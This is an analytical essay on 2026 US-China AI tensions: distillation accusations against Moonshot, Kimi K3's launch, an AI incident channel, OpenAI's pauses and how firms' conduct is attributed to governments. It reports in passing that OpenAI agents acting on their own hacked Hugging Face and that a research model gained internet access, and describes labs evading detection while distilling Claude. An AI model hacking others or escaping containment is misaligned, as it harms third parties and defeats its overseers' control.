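In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) had accused three labs of sending Claude more than 16 million queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax sent over 13 million, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, only about 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs used resellers that spread the queries across the accounts. Anthropic says it identified Moonshot by matching request metadata to the public profiles of the company's senior staff.

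Anthropic had a commercial interest in the accusation and did not publish the records behind this evidence. Still, its account is specific enough to be fairly good evidence that Moonshot queried Claude on a large scale. It cannot show that Moonshot used Fable, which Anthropic had not yet released.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, made that charge. According to Reuters' *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026), he said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. He may have had intelligence he could not publish.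 But Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, so his statement may not be independent of Anthropic's.

Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China, and had used such servers in Thailand. According to Stan's *White House* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the administration, though Nvidia had sales to protect. Using the chips in Thailand may have been legal anyway, because Washington did not restrict that kind of access until November.

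Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. The changes are real. A model's attention layers relate each token, roughly a word, to earlier ones. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that in three of every four of these layers, K3 updates a fixed-size memory instead of comparing each new token with all the previous ones. Moonshot says that this and other improvements made training about 2.5 times as efficient. But a better architecture helps a model learn more from its training data, whatever the source, so Moonshot could have made these changes and also distilled Claude.

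In the best-known defence, Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked that the company must have trained a new frontier model in just 15 days, counting from Fable's return on 1 July. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several AI experts called the accusation "political" or "reckless". Other researchers thought Moonshot might have had enough time.

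Xian was right that nobody trains a model of K3's size from scratch in 15 days, but Moonshot could have added Fable's answers at a later stage of training. Developers first spend months training a model on an enormous amount of text, and then use a much smaller set of examples to improve how it reasons, writes code and uses software tools. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its queries to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot also had more than 15 days, because Fable had been on sale before the June suspension.

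The amount of data is another reason to think distillation could have helped with only part of the work. If Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each (an assumption, since Anthropic gives no figure), they would total about 7 billion tokens. That is a tiny fraction of the trillions used in the first stage, but a large amount for the second.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude, probably mostly from Fable, was clearly part of the explanation for K3's abilities but nowhere near all of it. He added that K3's provisional score on an index of general ability was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. A score on trend needs no special explanation, although the trend itself may partly reflect years of distilling American models.

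Some later evidence suggests that distillation mattered. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Z.ai missed its November date for a new flagship partly because American labs had got better at blocking distillation. A lab that did not rely on distillation would not have had this problem. Moonshot seems to have coped better, since by Raschka's count its next model, K3.1 Pro, was closer to the American frontier at release than K3 had been.

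Moonshot probably learned something from Claude, but nobody has shown publicly how much of K3 came from Fable. None of the evidence points to the Chinese government. Every trace Anthropic described for the three labs led to the labs and their staff.

### How two companies' quarrel became two governments'

In February, Anthropic complained that the labs had broken its terms of service and its ban on Chinese customers. A company would normally go to court over this, but a foreign lab that works through resellers is hard to sue. Anthropic therefore had reason to present the dispute as a national matter. It warned that distilled models could reach authoritarian governments' armed forces and spies, and that the Chinese Communist Party controlled some foreign labs.

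Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* reports that in June Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee to accuse Alibaba of a larger campaign, involving 28.8 million exchanges. But Washington had no obvious remedy. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that existing export controls did not cover distillation.

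American officials then described the offence in increasingly national terms. Kratsios spoke of stolen "proprietary US technology". Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it a heist of American intellectual property. Bessent warned that "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks" by Chinese firms could lead to financial sanctions or a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Trump threatened to block Americans' access to Chinese models, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Such a ban would have affected Chinese developers whom nobody had accused of anything. Several experts whom Shen cites doubted that any theft had occurred, since nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

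The Chinese Ministry of Commerce answered in the same way. Its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) defended "Chinese AI enterprises" in general and accused the "U.S. side" of hegemonic behaviour. The ministry also borrowed from Moonshot, repeating Xian's argument about the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases. Its one example of Chinese success was front-end coding, where K3 had done best. In the introduction to its translation, CSET notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that companies in both countries do it.

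The ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) describes at least one likely example: Thinking Machines, an American developer, used an earlier Kimi model to generate training data for a model it released the day before K3's launch. The cases differ, because Moonshot gives its models away for others to use and modify, while Anthropic had barred Chinese customers. The ministry's argument also works only if American companies and the American government count as a single party. Thinking Machines' use of Kimi would make Kratsios a hypocrite only if he was answerable for what the company did.

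On the day Kratsios defended Anthropic, the administration was still fighting the company in two courts. A Chinese reader could have read his defence as a sign that Anthropic works for Washington, but the administration could defend the company against a Chinese rival without controlling it or even liking it. Likewise, the ministry's statement came 11 days after K3's launch and, like Beijing's later praise of DeepSeek, doesn't show who decided on the launch.

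### The launch beside Xi's speech

Moonshot announced K3 the day before Xi opened the conference in Shanghai. The introduction to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the conference, calls the release "seemingly coordinated", but the contributors offer no evidence for this beyond the timing.

Moonshot had several reasons of its own to launch that week. The conference is the Chinese industry's main annual event, and Xinhua's *China to host 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai in July* (2026) shows that officials had announced it by 17 June, so any company could plan around it. Moonshot had raised $2 billion in May and was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. After the launch it told investors that it planned to list within six months, according to a Bloomberg report that Mowshowitz quotes. Z.ai, DeepSeek and the delivery company Meituan had all released large models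 since April, and a company about to seek investors would want to outdo them in front of as large an audience as possible.

K3's timing also fits Moonshot's own release schedule. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, dates K2's release to July 2025. The Business Times reports that the company usually puts out a major release every six months, and July 2026 is two six-month intervals after K2.

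Samm Sacks of New America, who visited Moonshot's stand at the conference, found it plainer than the others, with free tokens on offer to people who followed the company on social media. If the government had planned K3 as the showpiece of the week, it might have given Moonshot a better stand and had the weights released by 17 July, when Xi praised open source. Moonshot published them on 27 July. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports that the company also released a technical report and some of its training software that day.

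Moonshot cannot have timed the release of the weights to match the ministry's reply to Washington, unless it knew of the reply well in advance. The two came out on the same day, another coincidence that looks arranged, but Moonshot had promised the weights earlier in the month, and DW had reported by 23 July that they would be available the following week.

A Beijing company was unlikely to risk annoying the leadership on the eve of Xi's speech, so someone at Moonshot may well have checked that officials did not mind. That would be permission, which is much weaker than direction. Even if an official had asked for that date, foreign governments would learn only that Beijing wanted publicity for Chinese AI, which it had already shown by sending Xi to open the conference. The timing is therefore very weak evidence of what Beijing intends to do with powerful models.

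The speech is much better evidence because there is no doubt about who gave it. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), the Chinese leader encouraged open source and objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security or put their own security above that of others. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thought the support for open source was notable because rising training costs and growing risks had led people to expect Chinese companies to start closing their models. She also saw a chance for China to make other countries dependent on its technology. A government seeking such dependence would have made the same promise, so the promise is some evidence of China's likely policy on open models but little evidence of whether its aims are friendly.

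Xi also referred to "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies believes this was his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI. She doubts that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it, since Chinese officials also use "control" to mean political control and reliance on domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group saw the greater attention to safety as a real but modest change that came as Chinese models neared the frontier, and she left open whether action would follow. Foreign governments could later check whether it did by looking at what Beijing required of companies like Moonshot.

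### What became of the threats

As far as the public record shows, by early December 2026 the US government had not sanctioned Moonshot, put it on the Entity List or banned Americans from using Chinese open models. In late November the government added Megaspeed and six other companies to the list, but Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) shows that all seven were in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, and that the stated reason was the risk of chip diversion.

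Beijing had reason to doubt Bessent's warning from the start. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that in June a panel of several departments had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. When Bessent spoke in July, Xi had yet to visit Washington, so the administration still had that reason to hold back. The ministry's threat of countermeasures committed Beijing to just as little, since it covered only actions that caused substantial harm to China's interests, and Washington took no such action against Moonshot by name.

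The American labs' own defences seem to have done more against distillation than the accusation or the threat of sanctions. By November, Moonshot's larger problem was computing power. People familiar with the company told Reuters that if it lost all its overseas computing, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more.

The November rule applies to Chinese-owned companies whether or not they ever queried Claude. A Chinese analyst could still take it as Bessent's threat carried out four months late, especially as it covers Thailand, where Kratsios had said Moonshot used Nvidia's servers.

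## September 2026: the president, the Treasury and the labs speak differently on AI limits

In the week beginning 20 September 2026, prominent Americans seemed to contradict each other about limiting AI. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, offered China a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI accidents. President Trump said he wanted to leave the technology as it was, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the United Nations for international rules. Xi Jinping was in Washington for part of that week, and his officials had to work out which of these men spoke for the United States.

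### From Sunday to Saturday

On 20 September, Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of trade talks, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), ends with one short sentence on AI and does not mention the proposal.

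On Monday Bessent told CNBC that he wanted the two governments to agree on the main risks, such as runaway AI agents and hostile non-state groups. In July, 700 OpenAI agents acting on their own had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management and said the labs could slow down at any time, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* ("Bessent says China and US will hold further AI safety talks in Shenzhen in two months", 2026).

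Trump told the UN General Assembly on Tuesday that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On Wednesday, Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted governments to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

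On Thursday morning Trump posted that AI would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). A few hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said both countries had a responsibility to manage AI for good and keep it under human control. The same day, China's commerce ministry announced the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

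Late on Friday night the White House published its account of the summit, announcing a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Chinese state media confirmed both on Saturday.

### Two texts of one agreement

The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. The Chinese text is an eight-point list released by the state broadcaster CCTV and reprinted as *中美达成八点成果共识* ("China and the US reach consensus on eight outcomes", 2026).

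| | White House | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | Artificial intelligence |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI incidents |

The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Chinese list does not mention this, and Chinese state media kept writing "AI". In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which covers the leaders' next meeting in November, Xi talks about AI, and "super intelligence" appears only in the summary of Trump's remarks. Xi may have agreed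 only not to object to the term.

The difference could mislead both sides. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, not only for AI far more capable than people, because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. A Chinese analyst who treated the term as a sign of ambition would now find it throughout American documents, even in the title of the November rule on renting chips. An American who took the White House's wording literally might wrongly conclude that Xi had committed China to pursuing superintelligence.

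Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) adds that nobody had explained what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November, the channel still had no publicly known staff or procedures, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### What the channel could do

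Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel could be the first US-China mechanism specifically for AI crises. He thought the two sides did not need strategic trust first, because the channel only acknowledges that they share vulnerabilities. Agreed contact points, types of incident and emergency procedures would help each side clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Past hotlines between the two countries have a discouraging record. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

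Suppose OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead of Hugging Face. Washington would call Beijing to explain that the agents belonged to a private company and had acted without orders. But a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. The call would be more convincing if it came before the bank noticed anything, since a real attacker would lose a great deal by warning the victim.

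But Washington could give that early warning only if OpenAI had told it promptly, and a company facing lawsuits and a falling valuation might prefer to investigate first. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore pointed out that the proposal left out the private sector, and he expected the channel to do little to reduce competition.

### The November meeting

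On 10 November, Bessent said that Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met on 19 November and discussed AI, but as of early December, neither government is known to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or an exchange of testing methods. In a Caixin article of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next", 2026), Gilad Abiri repeats that a session was due that month and suggests that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

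The meeting's one reported result on AI came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xinhua reported that Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks and for human control, but it did not mention a military agreement. A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

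Bessent described the understanding in two ways in the same interview. He first said humans would be involved in "any military decisions", and later that no *major* operation should begin without a human. The second version would allow weapons to choose their own targets once a commander had started the operation. Both versions go beyond the November 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the first would extend it further.

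Beijing could also compare Bessent's words to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons. US officials could reply that they objected to a supplier setting the rule, not to the rule itself. But if Washington wanted to convince Beijing that it was committed to human control, it could have written Anthropic's restriction into its own policy when it demanded a contract without that restriction.

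### Who was speaking for the United States

There is some gap between the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy, as Roytburg argues, but Trump and Bessent contradicted each other less than it seemed, because a warning system does not limit what either country may build. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made this distinction when he welcomed dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Reuters reported that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In November Bessent also said that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

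The three officials gave Beijing roughly the same message, that the United States would not slow down but wanted to hear about accidents. Beijing has good reason to believe that the United States would not slow down, because a government trying to look harmless would have promised restraint. But the officials' refusal to promise it shows only that they wanted a lead. They might have wanted it for domination or because they feared what China would do with one.

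Beijing had learned from chip exports to watch the president more than his departments. This time the Treasury was a better guide to what would happen next. Bessent's Sunday proposal became an agreement by Friday, whereas Trump's post on Thursday suggested nothing new was coming. Bessent had presumably cleared the proposal with Trump, who may have meant his post for American voters and companies that feared regulation.

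Altman and Amodei asked for international rules the day after the president rejected global control in the same city, which is fairly strong evidence that nobody was coordinating the American message. They were not speaking for the government, and their requests show what two companies wanted it to do. Amodei's second step, in which governments verify each other's commitments, would be the most useful part for Beijing, but only governments can agree to inspections.

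The two men did not speak for the whole industry either. Roytburg cites an NBC News interview that week with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as a sign that American technology companies were not united behind them. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger danger than powerful AI itself. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company, his staff could not use closed American models for defence because of the models' safeguards, so they used an open Chinese model. Roytburg adds that rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could most easily meet the testing and verification rules they were asking for.

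In July, Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026). Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which gave their claim some support. But a government confident of its lead would also want warning of an AI accident, so Washington's request for talks is weak evidence of how it judged the race.

### OpenAI's pauses

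OpenAI had already stopped some of its most important work when Altman told the Security Council that it would slow down again. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) that on 18 August OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

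The second pause began on the Sunday that Bessent met He Lifeng. OpenAI's explanation is enough to account for the pause, though the timing could be read as a coordinated American gesture. The company's agents had hacked another firm in July, so it would want to know how a model had reached the internet regardless of what the Treasury was doing.

OpenAI paused while its expensive computers and researchers waited and its competitors were free to carry on, which is decent evidence that the company will sometimes put containment ahead of speed. By Yoder's condition, the pauses are poor evidence about the American government, because a state that wanted to dominate its rivals would have been no less willing to see them happen. Such a state would also want its best lab to keep control of its models. No public evidence suggests that an official asked for either pause. The pauses should therefore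 lower Beijing's estimate of hostile intent by even less than the few points in the invented calculation at the start.

The government's reaction is slightly more informative than the pauses. On the second day of the September pause, Bessent said publicly that the labs could slow down whenever they liked. He may not have known that OpenAI had just done so. But if Washington had been running a crash programme to reach superintelligence first, a senior official would be unlikely to have told its leading developers they could slow down. This is modest evidence against a state-led race, and it fits with Trump's wish to leave AI alone. It does not show that Washington would welcome a long pause that let China catch up.

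OpenAI also now runs frontier training without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If the two governments agreed to a pause, OpenAI could therefore carry out its part quickly. Beijing would still need a way to check that it had, since outsiders know the dates of the September pause only because the company published them.

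### Xi's "human control" and China's labs

Roytburg notes that Xi's words about human control closely matched what speakers had told the Security Council the day before. The Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio had asked for AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". But Xi had already mentioned "loss of control" in Shanghai in July, so he did not need to borrow the idea. He may also have been thinking partly of political control again.

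Xi's statement committed China to nothing specific, and it let him look more responsible than Trump, who was standing next to him and had just ruled out change. Any Chinese government would have liked that, whether or not it intended to restrain its own labs.

The conduct of those labs does not show that the statement was empty. Moonshot published K3's weights ten days after Xi's speech in July, and DeepSeek published another open model three weeks after his visit to Washington. Neither the companies nor Beijing can make sure that a human stays in charge of every downloaded copy. But Moonshot and DeepSeek had commercial reasons to publish, just as OpenAI had its own reasons to stop. An American official who called the releases hypocrisy would be making the same mistake as a Chinese official who treated OpenAI's pause as a sign of restraint by Washington.

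Beijing's own decisions are a better test of its intentions. If the commerce ministry adopts its draft rules with automatic approval for open-source releases, foreign governments can infer that Beijing's idea of "human control" does not require keeping a powerful model's weights private. A rule requiring Chinese labs to test for loss of control before publishing a model would suggest that it sometimes does.

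American agencies had already tried to connect the labs' conduct to the Chinese state. On 8 September, the National Security Agency and two other agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. Lim and Kok report that the agencies thought this had probably happened with "Chinese government awareness", and that Beijing called the accusation groundless. Awareness is a much weaker charge than direction. If it is true, Chinese officials let the copying continue, probably because they wanted their companies to catch up. That would be some evidence of how Beijing weighs American complaints against its own industry, but very little evidence of whether Xi means to keep AI under human control.

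Beijing also complained that Washington's actions did not match its words. A China Daily editorial of 12 November, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* ("US-China dialogue and cooperation on AI help to control risks", 2026), accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the administration issued its rule on overseas data centres. The rule was an official act, unlike Altman's promise to slow down or Moonshot's decision to publish, so Beijing could reasonably treat it as evidence of what Washington wanted.

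## Why Chinese and American firms' conduct is attributed to their governments differently

American officials often attribute a Chinese company's actions to China, but attribute similar actions by an American company to the company alone. This might be prejudice, or it might reflect Beijing's greater control over its firms. Foreign analysts need to know how much of the difference is justified, because that determines how much they can infer about Beijing's intentions from a Chinese model release.

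### Similar acts, different descriptions

| Kind of act | Chinese company | American company |
|---|---|---|
| Military work | The Pentagon calls Alibaba a "Chinese military company" because of its links to two government bodies | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI took Pentagon awards of up to $200 million each and still count as commercial suppliers |
| Open release | Two House chairmen called it a deliberate state strategy | The AI Action Plan left the decision to the developer |
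| Data access | OpenAI warned that the Communist Party could make DeepSeek hand over users' data | Under a 2018 law, American authorities can make American providers hand over data stored abroad, which officials regard as ordinary law enforcement |
| Copying | The White House accused China of distilling American models | Thinking Machines trained a model on Kimi's outputs as a business decision |

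In the copying dispute, the White House first accused "China". A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Collins's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. Both accusations came before Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing.

The pairs are imperfect. In the copying pair, only Anthropic had forbidden the use. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, and the House chairmen were arguing for restrictions, so both had reason to overstate Beijing's role. Some American officials were also more careful. The State Department eventually named companies, and in September three agencies claimed only that Beijing was probably aware of the copying. A better test would be an experiment in which researchers describe the same release to two groups of officials and change only the company's nationality.

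### The Pentagon's case against Alibaba and BYD

Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Pentagon to publish its attributions in a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) counts 17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries among the additions of 8 June 2026. The parents include Alibaba, the search company Baidu, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree. NPR's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD* links their inclusion to growing American wariness of military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of using private business for military purposes.

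The Pentagon has been unable to sign contracts with listed companies since 30 June 2026, and from 30 June 2027 it must also stop buying most of their products through other suppliers. DeepSeek and Moonshot were not among the 17 parent companies newly added to the list, although their models had alarmed Congress far more than anything Unitree had made. This may be because the law covers only companies with some operations in the United States.

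The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives the grounds for listing Alibaba in two sentences. Alibaba is "indirectly affiliated" with the commission that supervises state-owned companies, and it contributes to China's defence industry because it is affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The entry for Baidu is identical except for the name. The entry for BYD adds that the company is in, or affiliated with, a military-civil fusion zone. None of the three mentions work for the army.

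Alibaba sued, denying any relationship with the commission and saying that every company operating in China, including American ones, has to comply with the ministry (Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*). "A regulator is not an affiliate," Alibaba wrote in its petition. The Pentagon also gives Congress a classified version of the list, so it may have evidence against Alibaba that it cannot publish. But it doesn't need much evidence, because since December 2024 the law has covered companies that are merely "affiliated with" certain state bodies, which it defines as being "in close formal or informal association" with them. A company can therefore qualify without having done anything on the state's behalf.

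WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drug companies, sued the Pentagon over its listing, and the Pentagon had to produce an internal report on its reasoning. According to the report, a fund run by a state-owned aircraft maker held 5.32 per cent of WuXi. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that officials had misread two web pages. WuXi's shares made up 5.32 per cent of the fund's assets, and by WuXi's calculation, the fund had owned about 0.001 per cent of the company.

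The report also said that WuXi had run drug studies in partnership with state-supervised universities and an army hospital, but the source it cited listed WuXi or its subsidiaries only as an outside laboratory. Boasberg pointed out that the same source listed the University of Michigan as the applicant for a study at a hospital affiliated with one of those universities, so by the report's reasoning Michigan would also be a Chinese military company.

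Boasberg blocked WuXi's listing on 7 August. In November the Pentagon took the company off the list but reserved the right to put it back (Zhang, 2026, *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*). Alibaba has had less success. In October a judge stopped the government from denying contracts to companies that deal with Alibaba's lobbyists, but Alibaba stayed on the list while it continued its challenge (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*).

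The bad report shows how little evidence officials needed before they called a private company an instrument of the Chinese military, though it does not discredit the whole list of 188 entities, many of which the Chinese state openly owns. Diplomacy also affected the timing. The Pentagon published a similar list in February and withdrew it within about an hour. According to FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, the administration withdrew it ahead of Trump's trip to Beijing. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the list depended partly on what the US government wanted from them at the time.

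### Beijing's reply

On 22 June China's commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 10 American entities. The finance ministry told government bodies to stop buying the products of 46 American companies. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) says this was probably a response to the Pentagon's list.

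Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026) had put the chance of retaliation at about 30 per cent, because Beijing had only complained when the Pentagon listed Tencent and the battery maker CATL in 2025. It judged the measures largely symbolic. Most of the 10 entities, none of which is an AI lab, were defence contractors that already did little business with China, and the purchasing ban exempted goods that American-owned companies make there.

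Beijing's retaliation is weak evidence of how it attributes conduct, because a government can punish a foreign company without believing that the company acts for a rival government. Its choice of targets is more informative. Most of the targeted companies depend on the Pentagon, which agreed in July 2025 to become the largest shareholder in one of them, the rare-earth producer MP Materials. That shareholding is a closer tie than any in the published grounds for listing Alibaba.

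Other Chinese sources are mixed. Military researchers treated AlphaGo as a form of American power, and the internet regulator suspected Nvidia's chips of containing backdoors. But the official press mostly attributed the American labs' warnings about China to commercial interest. After Boasberg's ruling, *US judge’s halt to Pentagon's 'military company' label on WuXi AppTec* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-backed Global Times, quoted experts who thought Chinese companies should use American courts more. That advice makes sense only if the courts are at least partly independent of Washington, though state media had an obvious reason to publicise a Chinese company's victory. In China, suspicion of foreign companies seems strongest among people who work on security, and the same is probably true in the United States.

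### How Beijing ties companies to the state

There are good reasons to suspect government involvement more readily in a Chinese company's conduct than in an American one's. In *Beyond Ownership* (2015), the legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued that ownership is a poor guide to how close a Chinese company is to the state. Of China's 100 largest private companies, 95 had a founder or controller who belonged, or had once belonged, to a party-state body such as a people's congress. That figure is better evidence of closeness than of obedience, because business owners may join a people's congress to protect themselves. Like state-owned companies, large private ones depended on official favour for subsidies and market access. Milhaupt and Zheng also thought the state had less control over the companies it owned than foreigners assumed.

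The ties have since become tighter. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, in *Party-state capitalism in China*, argue that the Communist Party now puts its own political survival ahead of economic development and increasingly uses its power to discipline private capital. It expects entrepreneurs to follow the party line, and foreign corporations in China as well. It has several means of influence:

- A company with three or more party members is supposed to have a party organisation, and company law requires the firm to support its activities.
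- The state sometimes buys a very small stake that comes with a say in management. In 2021 a state-backed fund took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board.
- The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work.
- Under rules from 2021, makers of network products must report security flaws to MIIT within 48 hours, which could give state hackers time to use a flaw before anyone repairs it.

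Beijing enforces these expectations. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that much of the internet relies on, and told the American foundation that maintains it. MIIT suspended a security partnership with the business for six months because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. Other companies will have learned from this, so Beijing influences what they do even without explicit orders.

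Courts are probably the most important difference. Within a month of Trump ordering agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, a judge temporarily blocked the order and its accompanying measures, according to Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic* (2026). Chinese law excludes acts of state in defence and foreign affairs from suits against the government, and the party supervises the judges. Any DeepSeek employees who objected to surrendering their passports had little prospect of a similar remedy.

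### How far the difference goes

The Log4j episode is also evidence of Alibaba's independence from the Chinese government. Its engineer followed normal professional practice by reporting the flaw to the people who could fix it. Four and a half years later, the Pentagon listed Alibaba because of its affiliation with the ministry that had punished it for the engineer's disclosure.

BYD's conduct is similar. In May 2025 it cut prices sharply, and within days MIIT criticised price wars in the car industry. The ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York in June 2021 although the internet regulator had reportedly urged it to wait. Regulators soon had its app removed from Chinese app stores and fined it about $1.2 billion a year later. The punishment shows how strong the state is, but it also shows that Didi had not been carrying out Beijing's wishes.

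Chinese officials do not all want the same thing. Provinces compete to build up their own companies, and some local governments backed computing projects built around restricted Nvidia chips while customs officers were trying to keep those chips out. A company working on such a project may be following one part of the state while defying another. Chinese AI developers also compete with one another, and DeepSeek was privately funded at least until 2026.

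American officials also have considerable powers over firms. Yahoo resisted a government demand for foreign users' communications in 2007, challenged it before a secret court and lost in 2008. The government had threatened Yahoo with fines of $250,000 a day, which the public learned only in 2014. The US Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic is the clearest case in 2025 and 2026 of a state directing an AI company's conduct.

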